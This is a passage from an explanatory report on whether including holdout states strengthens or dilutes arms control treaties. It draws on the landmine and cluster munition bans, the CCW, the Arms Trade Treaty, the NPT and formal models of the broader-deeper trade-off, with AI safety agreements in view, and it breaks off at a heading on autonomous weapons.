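# Holdout states in arms control talks: whether including them strengthens or dilutes a treaty, and what this means for AI safety agreements

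## Holdout states, decision rules and five treaties

In arms control treaties, states agree to limit, give up or stop trading particular weapons. The states that rely most on a weapon tend to be the least willing to restrict it, so negotiators repeatedly face a choice between a weak text that the main users will sign and a strong one that those states will reject.

Landmines are covered by both kinds of treaty. In May 1996 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons, agreed tighter limits on mines. The United States, Russia and China took part, and all three later accepted the limits. Sixteen months later a different set of states agreed a total ban on anti-personnel mines, the kind that a person sets off by stepping on them. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), none of those three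 powers has ever joined the ban. The ban has 162 members and the 1996 limits have 107, but it is much less clear which treaty is ahead when they are compared by the number of mines their members gave up or kept.

Governments that want international rules on advanced AI face a similar choice between including holdouts and proceeding without them, because the strongest systems come from very few countries, chiefly the United States and China. There is no long record of AI treaties to learn from, but decades of weapons treaties include examples of both approaches.

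A holdout state is one whose conduct matters to a treaty's aim and which resists its rules, either from inside the talks or by staying away. The Arms Trade Treaty, for example, sets rules for exporting and importing conventional weapons. Bhutan and India are both non-parties, meaning that the treaty does not legally bind them, but only India is a holdout, because only its absence makes much difference to the arms trade.

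Some holdouts bargain, joining the talks and offering to sign in return for exemptions, longer deadlines or weaker wording. Others block, taking part in the talks to prevent a binding agreement. Still others stay away, or send observers and sign nothing. A state can move from one approach to another. The United States asked for exceptions in the final talks on the mine ban and stayed out when it did not get them.

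It is hard for negotiators to tell a state that is bargaining from one that is blocking, because both present a list of objections. The difference is whether the state would accept any worthwhile text. Negotiators who mistake a blocker for a bargainer weaken the text and still do not get the state's signature.

### Consensus talks and like-minded talks

A reluctant state's influence depends heavily on the decision rule. Under a consensus rule, a conference adopts a text only if no participating state objects. This is slightly looser than unanimity, because a government that dislikes a text can let it through without voting for it. But every participant holds a veto, and in the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum of 65 states in Geneva, one government's opposition can be enough to stop negotiations that most of the others want. The rule can also hide the extent of opposition from outsiders,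 because several states that dislike a proposal may let one delegation take the blame for blocking it.

There is still a serious case for consensus, because a rule about weapons is more valuable if the states that own them have agreed to it, and a state that helped write a text has less excuse for ignoring it. Ebo (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, a paper from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), weighs progress against the legitimacy that consensus brings.

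In a like-minded process, the talks are open to states that accept the aim in advance, and those states can usually adopt a text by vote. Before the Dublin conference that finished the ban on cluster munitions (bombs and shells that scatter many smaller explosives), the participating states endorsed a declaration, reproduced in The Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions*, that set the goal of concluding a prohibition there in May 2008. They invited every other state to join them, but a state that joined could no longer reasonably argue about whether to have a prohibition, only about its definitions and deadlines. This approach keeps out most blockers, but also some states that might have bargained.

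### Where in a treaty's life a holdout has power

Treaties go through a fairly standard series of steps, and a reluctant state's power changes along the way.

Holdouts can first resist at the mandate, the decision to open talks on a given subject. Under consensus, resistance is easiest at this stage, because an objector only has to insist on vague terms. The CCW has a group working on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Its mandate, set out in CCW (2025), is to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus and "without prejudging its nature". A government that opposes any treaty on these weapons can accept that wording for years. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported in September that 128 states had agreed on a text, but the mandate does not oblige them to turn it into a treaty.

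During negotiations, holdouts trade their consent for changes in the wording. They can also use procedure to hold up the talks. According to the CCW's report of the twenty-seventh annual conference on its amended mine protocol, in November 2025, the members did not adopt an agenda or confirm their rules of procedure because they had no consensus on either.

A single state can block adoption, the step that fixes a treaty's text, under a consensus rule, but under a voting rule it can only vote against the text or walk out. The negotiators of the Arms Trade Treaty failed to reach consensus and took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in April 2013 by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, according to the Arms Trade Treaty's *Treaty Status*.

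Signing comes next and commits a state to less than it seems to. A signatory announces that it intends to join and, under the general law of treaties, must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The treaty's own rules do not bind it yet, and it can change its mind. The United States signed the Arms Trade Treaty in September 2013 but never ratified it, and the treaty's secretariat now lists it as a signatory that no longer intends to become a party.

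Ratification is the step at which a state consents to be bound, usually after its parliament has approved. A legislature can hold out at this point even if the diplomats promised to join. Governments can also attach statements about how they read the text. The mine ban allows no reservations (formal opt-outs from particular duties). But the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, the official record of the ban, includes declarations by Australia, Canada, Poland, the United Kingdom and others that, in their view, merely taking part in joint operations with states that still use mines does not break the ban. Australia also defined "use" as physically laying the mine, which leaves it free to benefit from mines that someone else has laid. In effect, an ally outside the treaty had softened it for members.

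A treaty binds no one until enough states have ratified it for it to enter into force. If the threshold is simply a number of states, no single state can block entry into force, but if the treaty lists states that must ratify, each of them has a veto that no vote can override. After the treaty enters into force, other states may still accede, which means joining late and accepting the text as it stands. A state that stays away from the talks gives up its say over the wording but can wait to see how the treaty works. China abstained on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 and joined in July 2020, according to the United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty* record.

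A state can also become a holdout by withdrawing from a treaty it has joined. A party to the mine ban must give six months' notice, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025) notes that the withdrawal is delayed if the state is in an armed conflict during that period. A threat to withdraw can influence the other members much as a veto does, but more slowly.

So a holdout in consensus talks has most of its power early, over what the text requires. Excluding it moves that power to the later steps, when it can decline to sign and carry on as before. The talks go faster, but they end without settling the disagreement with the holdout.

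### What makes a treaty strong

People may mean different things when they call a treaty strong. One is depth, or how far the treaty requires its members to depart from what they would otherwise do. Strict wording doesn't guarantee depth, and the depth of the same article can vary between members. A total ban on mines changes nothing for a state that never owned or wanted them, but it required a lot of Finland, which has a long border with Russia, joined in 2012 and has now left.

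Coverage is the share of the relevant weapons, trade or capability held by the states that a treaty binds. The number of member states is a poor substitute for it. According to the ATT Secretariat's *Status of Participation* (2026), 33 of the 50 largest arms exporters between 2021 and 2025 (66 percent) are parties to the Arms Trade Treaty, but they accounted for less than half of the trade. More than two-fifths came from states that signed but did not ratify, of which the United States was by far the largest exporter. Similarly, more than 80 percent of the world's states belong to the mine ban, but according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Universalization*, six states outside it (China, India, South Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States) may together hold tens of millions of mines.

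A treaty can also be judged by compliance, meaning whether members do what they promised. The secretariat of the cluster munitions ban reports that all 41 members that declared stockpiles have destroyed them, a total of 178.5 million submunitions (Convention on Cluster Munitions 2026). That is about as good as compliance gets in arms control, but only 60 percent of members filed their annual report in 2025. *Status of Reporting* (Nijs 2026) gives a rate of 61 percent for the Arms Trade Treaty. Compliance figures mean little without considering how much a treaty demands, since members can easily obey one that asks for nothing new. The stockpile figure also covers only states that chose to join, which are the ones most willing to disarm.

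A treaty may also influence non-parties. If enough states ban a weapon, using or selling it may become politically damaging even for governments that never signed. This effect, usually called stigma, is the main reason to think that a treaty without the major powers could still change what they do, and it is the hardest of the four things to measure. The mine ban's secretariat credits the fall in mine use partly to outsiders' acceptance of the treaty's provisions, though it is not a neutral judge of its own treaty. Twenty non-parties have voted every year since 2021 for the UN resolution supporting the ban on cluster munitions, which is some evidence of influence, but a vote requires little of them. Over the same years, other non-parties kept making the weapon. Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) reports new production in Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and South Korea.

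Comparing treaty texts cannot settle whether to include holdouts, because a text shows a treaty's depth but none of the other measures. States that already agree can write whatever terms they like when the states that would object are absent, so comparing texts will nearly always favour the like-minded treaty. Comparing membership lists has the opposite bias, since consensus talks exist to keep the big states in. Either method determines the answer before any evidence is considered. The treaties should instead be compared by how many weapons states end up making, selling and using with each one in place. That depends on how much depth negotiators gave up for each gain in coverage, a trade-off that political scientists have modelled formally.

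### Five treaties compared

Most of the evidence comes from five treaties: the CCW, the mine ban, the cluster munitions ban, the Arms Trade Treaty and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Under the NPT, the oldest of the five, five states may keep nuclear weapons for the time being and all other members promise never to acquire them.

The United Nations record still lists 166 parties to the mine ban, but it also carries withdrawal notices from Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all of which had taken effect by 20 February 2026. Subtracting those five and adding Lebanon, which joined on 1 May according to The Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026), gives 162. The cluster munitions ban has lost one member, Lithuania, which left on 6 March 2025 according to the United Nations' *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2025), and now has 112. UNODA's *High Contracting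 Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 128 parties to the CCW. The usual figure for the NPT is 191, which includes North Korea even though that country announced its withdrawal in 2003.

In the table, "missing" means a state with a large stake did not sign, did not take part, or abstained when the others adopted the text.

| Treaty | Adopted | Forum | Decision rule | Major states missing at adoption | Ratifications needed | Parties |
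|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | Eighteen-nation disarmament committee in Geneva, then UN General Assembly | Joint US and Soviet draft, then Assembly vote | China, France, India | United States, United Kingdom, Soviet Union and 40 others | 191 |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | 1980 | UN conference in Geneva | Consensus | None | 20 | 128 |
| Mine ban (Ottawa Treaty) | 1997 | Like-minded process, final conference in Oslo | Vote possible | China, India, Pakistan, Russia, United States | 40 | 162 |
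| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 2008 | Like-minded process, final conference in Dublin | Vote possible | China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, United States | 30 | 112 |
| Arms Trade Treaty | 2013 | UN conferences, then UN General Assembly | Consensus, then Assembly vote | China, India, Russia | 50 | 118 |

The only treaty in the table with no major state missing is the one that states negotiated by consensus from start to finish. This pattern is weak evidence, because there are only five cases and states did not choose forums at random. The campaigns for the two bans left the CCW because the main users of those weapons would not accept a prohibition there. The NPT also fits the pattern badly. It went to a vote, and two of the five states it recognises as nuclear powers, China and France, stayed out for more than two decades. Both joined in 1992, and the treaty now has more members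 than any of the others.

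## When a reluctant member lowers the common standard

Political scientists use the term "broader-deeper trade-off" for the choice between a treaty with many members and one that requires a lot of them. "Broader" means more members, not necessarily more coverage. The reasoning is that a state signs only terms it finds acceptable, so each reluctant state that joins weakens the terms for everyone else. That follows if all members must accept the same duty, but it is much less clear if they can accept different ones.

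### One standard for everyone

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) gave the argument its best-known formal version in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*. They studied which states an organisation admits, in what order and how quickly, and concluded that organisations that start small and expand later tend to achieve deeper cooperation than those that start with many members.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, simplifies the model of Downs and his co-authors to eleven states that pollute the same body of water. State 1 wants to pollute least, state 2 slightly more, and so on up to state 11. The members vote on a single level of pollution for all of them. Under majority voting they choose the middle state's preferred level, because that state and everyone on one side of it can outvote any proposal to move the other way.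 If all eleven join, they choose state 6's preferred level. If only states 1 to 5 join, they choose state 3's, which is stricter. The five can admit other states later, once those states are willing to accept the stricter level. Downs and his co-authors assumed a two-thirds majority, but this does not change the argument.

The founding of the European Community fits this account. Six states created it, and some other Western European governments would never have agreed to so much integration.

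The model shows how strict a treaty is for its members, but a strict treaty may still leave a lot of pollution because the states outside it keep polluting as before.

### An example with eleven states

We can apply the same line of states to weapons. Suppose state 1 wants one unit of some weapon, state 2 wants two, and so on up to state 11, which wants eleven. Without a treaty they hold 66 units in total. The table gives the number left under several possible agreements. A state that wants less than an agreement's cap keeps what it has.

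| Agreement | Units left |
|---|---|
| No treaty | 66 |
| Cap of 3 on states 1 to 5 | 63 |
| Cap of 6 on all eleven states | 51 |
| Cap of 6, but states 9, 10 and 11 refuse it | 63 |
| Cap of 6, which state 11 vetoes under a consensus rule | 66 |
| Total ban among states 1 to 5 | 51 |
| One-third cut by all eleven states | 44 |

The cap of 3 is stricter than the cap of 6 but removes only three units, one from state 4 and two from state 5. The cap of 6 removes fifteen because it applies to states 7 to 11, which hold about two-thirds of the weapons. But if states 9, 10 and 11 refuse the cap, only states 7 and 8 give anything up, and the treaty removes three units, no more than the small treaty does. Under a consensus rule, state 11 can block the treaty alone and keep all 66 units in place.

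Suppose negotiators had to choose between the five-state cap and consensus talks that would end in either a cap of 6 for everyone or nothing. The talks would be the better choice if they had more than a one-in-five chance of success, since a one-in-five chance of removing fifteen units is worth the same as removing three for certain. In practice the chance would need to be higher, because failed talks also take time.

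The five light holders could also give up the weapon altogether. That would remove fifteen units, as many as the cap of 6 removes when every state accepts it. A small treaty can therefore remove as many weapons as a large one if its members give up enough. But the six heaviest holders would own all 51 remaining units, which matters if those states are the most likely to use them.

Caps also have a weakness, which Gilligan notes in the voting model. Members that want less than the common level can move up to it. If states 1 and 2 built up to the cap of 3, the five-state treaty would leave 66 units and achieve nothing.

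The one-third cut removes the most. It leaves members at very different levels, with state 11 keeping more than seven units and state 1 keeping two-thirds of a unit. States 1 to 5 hold ten units in total, compared with twelve under the cap of 3 that they would have chosen for themselves. Of these five, only state 5 keeps more than it would under the cap, and only slightly. The heavy holders have joined, and the light holders' commitments are stronger as a group.

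The example does not explain why the heavy holders would accept any of this. State 11 wants eleven units and so far has no reason to settle for six.

### When members can accept different duties

Gilligan argues that the trade-off comes from the assumption that all members must set their policy at the same level. He imagines two states that are committed to cleaning up shared water and a third that is not. If the committed pair can agree on strict limits, they have no reason to pollute more when the third state joins. Doing so would not make the treaty more attractive to the third state, which wants to pollute freely but does not want its neighbours to. All three do better if the pair keep their strict limits and the third accepts a mild one.

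To test this idea, Gilligan modeled how states negotiate and then enforce a treaty. Each state loses when its own policy differs from the one it prefers and when other states pollute. The first loss grows with the square of the difference, and the second with the square of each other state's pollution. State 11 in the weapons example therefore has a reason to disarm, if it dislikes other states' weapons as much as Gilligan's states dislike each other's pollution. Under the cap of 6, it gives up five units and loses 25. In return, states 7 to 10 give up ten units between them, which reduces state 11's losses by 150.

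In the model's bargaining phase, a randomly chosen state proposes a treaty, deciding which states to invite and what level to set for each member. The treaty takes effect only if every invited state accepts. Otherwise, the process repeats with a new random choice of proposer until a proposal succeeds.

In the enforcement phase that follows, members choose whether to comply or cheat in each of many periods. When one cheats, the others return to their old pollution levels for a fixed time and then resume cooperation. This punishment also hurts the members that impose it, because they cannot direct the extra pollution at the cheat alone. A proposal therefore works only if each invited state does at least as well by accepting as by waiting for another round, and at least as well by complying as by cheating and taking the punishment.

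Under these rules the proposer invites every state. Adding a member never weakens the other invited states' duties and can make them stricter. Even a small cut by the newcomer leaves the existing members better off than they need to be to sign, so the proposer can ask more of them.

Gilligan gives an example with five states, four of which want a pollution level of 1 while the fifth wants 2, so they start at a total of 6. A treaty among all five cuts the total to 2.18. The fifth state cuts its level by only a third, to 1.34, while the proposer, one of the other four, falls to 0.51 and the remaining three to 0.11 each. A treaty without the fifth state cuts the total only to 3.47, with the proposer at 0.47 and the other three at 0.33 each. Including the reluctant state therefore makes most of the willing states cut more. The state that drafts the text also has an advantage, since in the five-state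 treaty it keeps more than four times as much pollution as each of the other light polluters.

However, the fifth state would prefer to stay outside. On Gilligan's measure of how well each state does, it scores −0.74 inside the treaty and −0.55 if the other four cooperate without it. It signs because the model's rules do not allow that second outcome. If it refuses, nobody cooperates until the next round, and without cooperation it scores −4.

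Gilligan acknowledges that this is a limitation, because real treaties usually take effect without every relevant state. His model shows that a reluctant state can join without weakening the others' duties, but not that it will join if it expects the others to go ahead anyway. State 11, for example, gets the benefit worth 150 and avoids the cost of 25 if the other ten states accept the cap of 6 without it.

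The bargaining is also unrealistically quick. The first proposal always succeeds because the states in the model know exactly what each of them will accept. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) gives a reason to expect delay. The more governments care about the future, the easier a treaty is to enforce, because a cheat has more to lose. But they also have more reason to hold out for better terms, because they'll live with the result for longer.

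### Free riding and the size of a treaty

Whether a state gains by staying outside a treaty depends on whether the members can keep its benefits to themselves. Economists call a benefit excludable if members can withhold it from outsiders, as governments can with lower tariffs, visas and extradition. A benefit is non-excludable if outsiders receive it regardless. Gilligan's examples are reductions in biological weapons and in chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A state has a single stockpile of biological weapons, so it cannot keep a small one for its dealings with members and a large one for everybody else. When members destroy their stockpiles, outsiders can free ride, becoming safer without giving up anything themselves.

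Treaties are open to free riding because, as Barrett (2000) points out, nobody can force a state to join, and often nobody can make it comply once it has joined. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that its members must find it in their own interest to stay and keep their promises. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) uses two models to show that such treaties can do little when many countries share a resource.

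A simplified example shows why. Suppose that ten states each have a weapon, that a state loses 10 by giving it up, and that each state's disarmament is worth 4 to every one of the ten, including itself. A state that disarms alone has a net loss of 6. If three disarm together, each receives 12 and loses 10, for a net gain of 2. None of the three will leave, because the other two would then lose by continuing and would stop as well. But a fourth state has no reason to join, since it gains 12 if it stays out and a net 6 if it joins. The treaty therefore stops at three members, although each state would have a net gain of 30 if all ten disarmed.

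Now suppose that each act of disarmament is worth only 1.5 to every state. Because each act is worth less, it takes seven states to make the treaty worthwhile. The treaty can therefore grow to seven members, but each gains only 0.5.

Barrett (1999) proved a more general version of this. He found that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation through a self-enforcing treaty, which means fewer than three for some problems and at least 200 for others. But a treaty can hold 200 or so countries together only when the gains from cooperation are small. A long membership list may therefore mean that the treaty changed very little, just as high compliance may.

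These results do not mean that a small treaty is best. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* compares narrow, deep and long-lasting agreements with broad, shallow and short-lived ones. In that model, membership can grow from a small start, and the broad agreements leave countries better off overall than the narrow ones do, with no country worse off.

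Treaty makers can also try to limit a treaty's benefits to its members, for example by restricting trade with outsiders, as in the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

### Tests on environmental and trade agreements

In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013), Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues tested whether demanding treaties attract fewer members. For 211 environmental treaties and protocols open to all countries, they recorded whether each text contained features such as numerical targets, monitoring or financial help, and counted how many countries had ratified it by 2006. They analyzed the counts with a negative binomial regression, which suits counts that vary widely, and controlled for how long each treaty had been open and what kind of problem it addressed.

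| Treaty feature | Difference in ratifications | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% | Yes |
| Assistance for any member | +79% | Yes |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% | Yes |

Specific targets seem to put some governments off, while assistance appears to bring many in. This suggests that negotiators can sometimes pay reluctant states to join instead of weakening the text. But the finding on targets is fragile, because the negative effect was small and not statistically significant in an earlier draft of the study. The researchers also could not rule out that monitoring and enforcement made no difference because the provisions in most environmental treaties are too weak to worry governments.

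Bernauer and his colleagues also studied only treaties that negotiators had finished. If negotiators had already softened a text to keep reluctant states on board, the trade-off would not show up in the data, and the researchers accept that they have probably underestimated how much specific targets deter states from ratifying. Their very large estimate for the effect of assistance may be too high. Treaties that need developing countries as members are the most likely to offer them money, so some of the extra ratifications may come from the subject of the treaty rather than the money.

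For questions about holdouts, the bigger difficulty is that the study counts countries and takes no account of how much each one pollutes.

In trade, researchers can measure what an agreement achieves as well as how many states sign it. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) began operating in 1948, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it in 1995. Both added many members and normally made decisions by consensus. In *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021) examined whether they became less effective as they grew.

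They used a gravity model, the standard tool for estimating how much two countries would trade given their size, the distance between them and other circumstances. They measured depth as the extra trade between two countries when both were members. The data covered 1948 to 2012, with 681,086 observations, each recording one country's imports from another in one year.

When GATT had ten members, membership was associated with about 20 percent more trade between a pair of countries. By the time it had around 60 members, in about 1964, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. WTO membership was associated with nearly 50 percent more trade in 1995, when the organization had 98 members, but the effect became indistinguishable from zero at about 148 members, which it reached by 2005. Smaller regional and bilateral trade agreements were associated with about 50 percent more trade on average.

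Bearce and his co-authors attribute the decline to consensus. As more governments joined, more of them could block new rules, and countries could replace the tariffs they had given up with other barriers the rules did not cover. Consensus also weakened enforcement. Under GATT, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. The WTO ended this, but any member could still block the appointment of appeal judges, and by December 2019 American objections had left only one judge in office. Consensus was supposed to keep every government on board, but Goldstein and Sykes, a political scientist and a lawyer at Stanford, argue that it eroded American support for the WTO, together with the requirement to accept WTO agreements as a single package and the conduct of the appeal judges. They describe the United States as having left informally under Trump.

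The statistical evidence is better for the WTO than for GATT. With a stricter method that used over a million observations, including pairs of countries that traded little or nothing, the WTO's decline remained but GATT showed no effect at any size. Even with the main method, the estimated decline for GATT across the full sample was within the usual margin of statistical error. The effect of membership might also have faded even if nobody else had joined, because tariffs were very high after the Second World War and governments made the easy cuts first.

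The environmental and trade studies are compatible because they measure different things. Bernauer and his colleagues asked whether demanding terms reduce the number of states that ratify, while Bearce and his co-authors asked whether an institution achieves less as its membership grows. Together, the studies suggest that a reluctant member may do less harm through its lighter obligations than through its power to block later decisions. If so, negotiators would do better to offer a holdout easier terms than a veto.

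### From tariffs and pollution to weapons

There is some reason to apply these results to arms control. Fearon argues that arms, trade and environmental treaties have the same basic structure, because governments must first agree on terms and then enforce them. But several of the models' assumptions fit weapons badly.

Adding up the units left, as in the eleven-state example, ignores who holds them. This doesn't matter for ozone-destroying chemicals, because a tonne does the same damage whoever releases it, but it matters a great deal for weapons. Finland has far more reason to worry about Russian mines than about Portuguese ones. Gilligan assumes that every state wants the others to have none of what a treaty restricts, which is reasonable for pollution but wrong for military allies. Several members of the mine ban took care to protect their right to operate alongside states that still use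 mines.

Gilligan also assumes that the level a state prefers for itself does not depend on what others do. But a government may be willing to hold fewer weapons if a rival agrees to disarm, and may want more if the rival refuses. While an outsider that pollutes does not make it more dangerous for members to cut their own pollution, an outsider that keeps its weapons can make disarmament dangerous for its neighbours, so its absence can weaken the commitment of states that have already joined. Neither the voting model nor Gilligan's accounts for this effect, which is a reason not to leave out states that members fear.

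Arms control agreements are also harder to enforce than trade agreements. Customs records show much of a government's trade policy, but a state can hide a weapons stockpile. In Gilligan's model, members punish a cheat by returning to their old policy levels. States that have destroyed their weapons and closed their factories may need years to rearm, and doing so would put neighbours that had not cheated at risk.

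The argument about identical duties carries over more easily. A total ban sets the same level, zero, for every member, so a state that insists on keeping some weapons can join only if the others relax the rule or grant it an exception. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's reasoning applies well to such a treaty. Gilligan accepts that a common policy is sometimes the whole point of an agreement, as with a shared currency. Supporters of a ban can reasonably say the same, since a weapon is harder to stigmatize when some members may keep it. Numerical limits leave more room for unequal terms, and states sometimes accept even a ban that exempts a few of them, as they did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

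The statistical results are the least applicable to arms control. Researchers can estimate how much two countries would trade without the WTO, but they can't estimate in the same way how many mines a government would have laid without a treaty. Five treaties are also too few for a regression. The best evidence on whether holdouts dilute weapons treaties comes from particular negotiations.

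## Consensus talks that include every major power: the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

The CCW is the best place to see how reluctant states affect a treaty text when they take part in the talks. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel are all members, and because members decide by consensus, none of them has ever had to accept a new rule it opposed. Members agreed to new limits on landmines in 1996, failed to agree on any for cluster munitions in 2011, and settled for a very diluted compromise on autonomous weapons on 21 November 2026.

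### Five protocols and a veto

The convention itself covers membership, amendments and the addition of new rules, while almost all its rules about weapons are in five attached protocols. These deal with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left after a war. A state must accept at least two protocols when it joins but need not accept the rest. The United States accepted two when it joined in 1995. It accepted the protocol on incendiary weapons only in 2009, and reserved the right to use them against military targets among civilians if it judged that other weapons would do more harm.

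So a state that dislikes a new protocol can already avoid it by not joining. The consensus rule also lets that state stop everyone else from adopting it. The evidence from trade suggested that negotiators would do better to offer a holdout easier terms than a veto, but the CCW gives it both.

The veto comes more from habit and the rules of procedure, which members reconfirm by consensus at each meeting, than from the treaty. Article 8 of the convention allows a conference of members to agree on new protocols and does not mention consensus. In September 2026 Panama suggested looking at Article 8 as another way forward, but members would presumably need consensus to change the practice too.

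Because a meeting cannot start without an agenda and rules, one government can stop it before anyone discusses a weapon. In March 2022 Russia complained of barriers to its participation and held up an expert session on autonomous weapons for two days. According to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, the Brazilian chair got the session started by making it informal. This ended the official recording and live stream, and Russia blocked a request to keep the stream running.

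In November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of the annual meeting unless the other members restricted observers, so that meeting also went ahead informally, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia's objections to civil society* (2024). The next year three regional groups could not find anyone to chair the annual meeting. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) shows that a Ugandan ambassador eventually became chair on the understanding that the meeting would last one day, with no general debate. Russia then blocked the agenda on the opening day of the November 2026 Review Conference, a larger meeting held about every five years, in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

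Campaigners with little sympathy for Russia wrote some of these accounts, but the official record of the mine protocol's 2025 conference, which never adopted an agenda, shows the same kind of breakdown.

### The case for keeping everyone in the room

Governments that defend the CCW mostly cite its membership. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the automatic transcript provided by the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, India praised the convention for bringing major military powers together with a wider membership. Japan and South Korea made similar points. South Africa wanted negotiations to begin but warned that moving them to another forum could deepen divisions between states. Russia called the CCW the best possible platform and said that talks elsewhere would be counterproductive. Russia's argument is less persuasive because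 it has blocked so many of the CCW's meetings.

The convention's record partly supports the defenders. In 1995 members banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. The United States, Russia and China all accepted the ban, and no army is known to have used such a laser in battle since. But the ban came before any army relied on these weapons, so states gave up little by accepting it. All three powers also accepted the 2003 protocol on unexploded munitions, the last one members agreed, though under much of it states need only do what is feasible.

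The argument for consensus is that a modest rule that a weapon's main users accept may change what armies do more than a strict rule they reject. That depends on how modest the rule is and whether the main users accept any rule at all.

### Landmines: limits that every big user could accept

The CCW's original mine protocol of 1980 covered only wars between states. By the early 1990s, mines were doing most of their harm in civil wars, in countries such as Cambodia and Angola. A Review Conference opened in Vienna in September 1995 but broke up without agreement on mines. Members reached agreement in Geneva on 3 May 1996. They extended the rules to civil wars, made the state that laid the mines responsible for clearing them after the fighting, and set new technical limits.

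| Subject | What the 1996 protocol requires | What it leaves legal |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | An anti-personnel mine must give a detector as strong a signal as eight grams of iron | Use of older mines for up to nine more years, if a state declared that it needed the delay |
| Mines laid by hand | Mines that do not destroy themselves must stay inside marked, fenced and guarded areas | Any number of mines in such areas |
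| Mines scattered by aircraft or artillery | At least nine in ten must destroy themselves within 30 days, and at most one in a thousand may still work after 120 days | Any number that meet the standard, and the same nine-year delay for older ones |
| Anti-vehicle mines | Self-destruction where feasible, for scattered ones | Mines that detectors cannot find, and hand-laid mines that stay live for decades |
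| Production and stockpiles | Nothing | All of it |

The definition of an anti-personnel mine was also weak because it covered only mines "primarily designed" to explode when a person came near. A government could argue that a mine with another main purpose did not count. The states that wrote the total ban the following year left "primarily" out of their definition.

The depth of the limits, meaning how much they required a state to change, varied widely among members. The United States pushed hardest for self-destructing mines but gave up little, because its scatterable mines were already built to self-destruct. China and Russia had large stocks of older mines that did not meet the standard, so they asked for more time and took the nine-year delay.

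The protocol did immediately ban the transfer of mines that failed its new standards, even for reluctant states that had delayed the other rules. China, which had been a large exporter of a mostly plastic mine that detectors could barely find, announced in 1996 that it would stop exporting mines that did not meet the standards. India, Pakistan, Israel and South Korea also accepted the protocol. None of these states has joined the total ban, so without the 1996 text, only the older, looser protocol or the general laws of war would restrain their use of mines.

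But the protocol did not stop them from using mines in large numbers. India and Pakistan, members since 1999, laid mines along much of their border during the crisis of 2001 and 2002. Russia has laid them across large parts of Ukraine since 2022. The protocol allows members to lay mines if they fence, mark and record the minefields, but these duties are hardest to carry out when a front line is moving.

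The states that thought the protocol far too weak went on to agree the total ban, so the protocol did not prevent a stronger treaty. For cluster munitions, the strict treaty came first.

### Cluster munitions: a draft that the strict states blocked

In November 2006 a group of CCW members wanted to negotiate on cluster munitions. The Review Conference agreed only "to consider the application and the implementation of existing international humanitarian law" for munitions that leave explosive remnants, according to the Swiss government's *Conference on classical inhuman weapons* (2006). Norway responded by starting the separate talks that led to the 2008 ban. In 2007, with those talks well under way, CCW members agreed to "negotiate a proposal" on cluster munitions. The United States had resisted negotiations until then, which suggests that the rival talks made the CCW more attractive to it.

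The negotiations ended at the Review Conference of November 2011 with a draft sixth protocol that would have outlawed every cluster munition made before 1980. Newer ones would have remained legal if they had a safeguard, such as a mechanism that makes the small explosives inside self-destruct. States could have kept using newer ones without a safeguard for up to twelve years.

The United States was the draft's main sponsor, and China, India, Israel, Russia and South Korea were among the states willing to work with it. American officials estimated that states outside the 2008 ban held 85 to 90 percent of the world's cluster munitions. They also said the draft would immediately prohibit more than two million American weapons, roughly a third of the American stockpile, containing over 100 million submunitions. That is more than half as many submunitions as all the ban's members have destroyed,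 so the draft was a large offer if judged only by the number of weapons covered.

Fifty states nonetheless backed a joint statement rejecting the text, and the conference ended without a protocol. Most of them had joined or signed the 2008 ban, which had been in force for a little over a year. They objected that the draft would give legal approval to newer weapons that they had just agreed to eliminate. They also argued that it would be the first treaty in this area of law to protect civilians less than an earlier one did. The ban also requires its members to discourage other states from using cluster munitions, which would have been awkward while helping to write rules for their use. But some members allied with the United States would have accepted lower standards for the main holders alongside a higher one for themselves.

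The draft's supporters had a reasonable case, because fifteen years later no treaty specifically limits the cluster munitions of the countries that hold the most. But the weapons it would have banned immediately were more than thirty years old, and armies were likely to scrap many of them anyway. A second treaty that approves most modern versions could also weaken the stigma that the ban creates, though nobody can say by how much.

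The main users took part in the talks and were willing to accept a limit, but, unusually, governments that wanted a stronger one blocked it. Ambitious states can use a veto as well as reluctant ones, and here the ambitious ones could reject a weaker deal because they already had a treaty of their own.

### Autonomous weapons: twelve years before a draft

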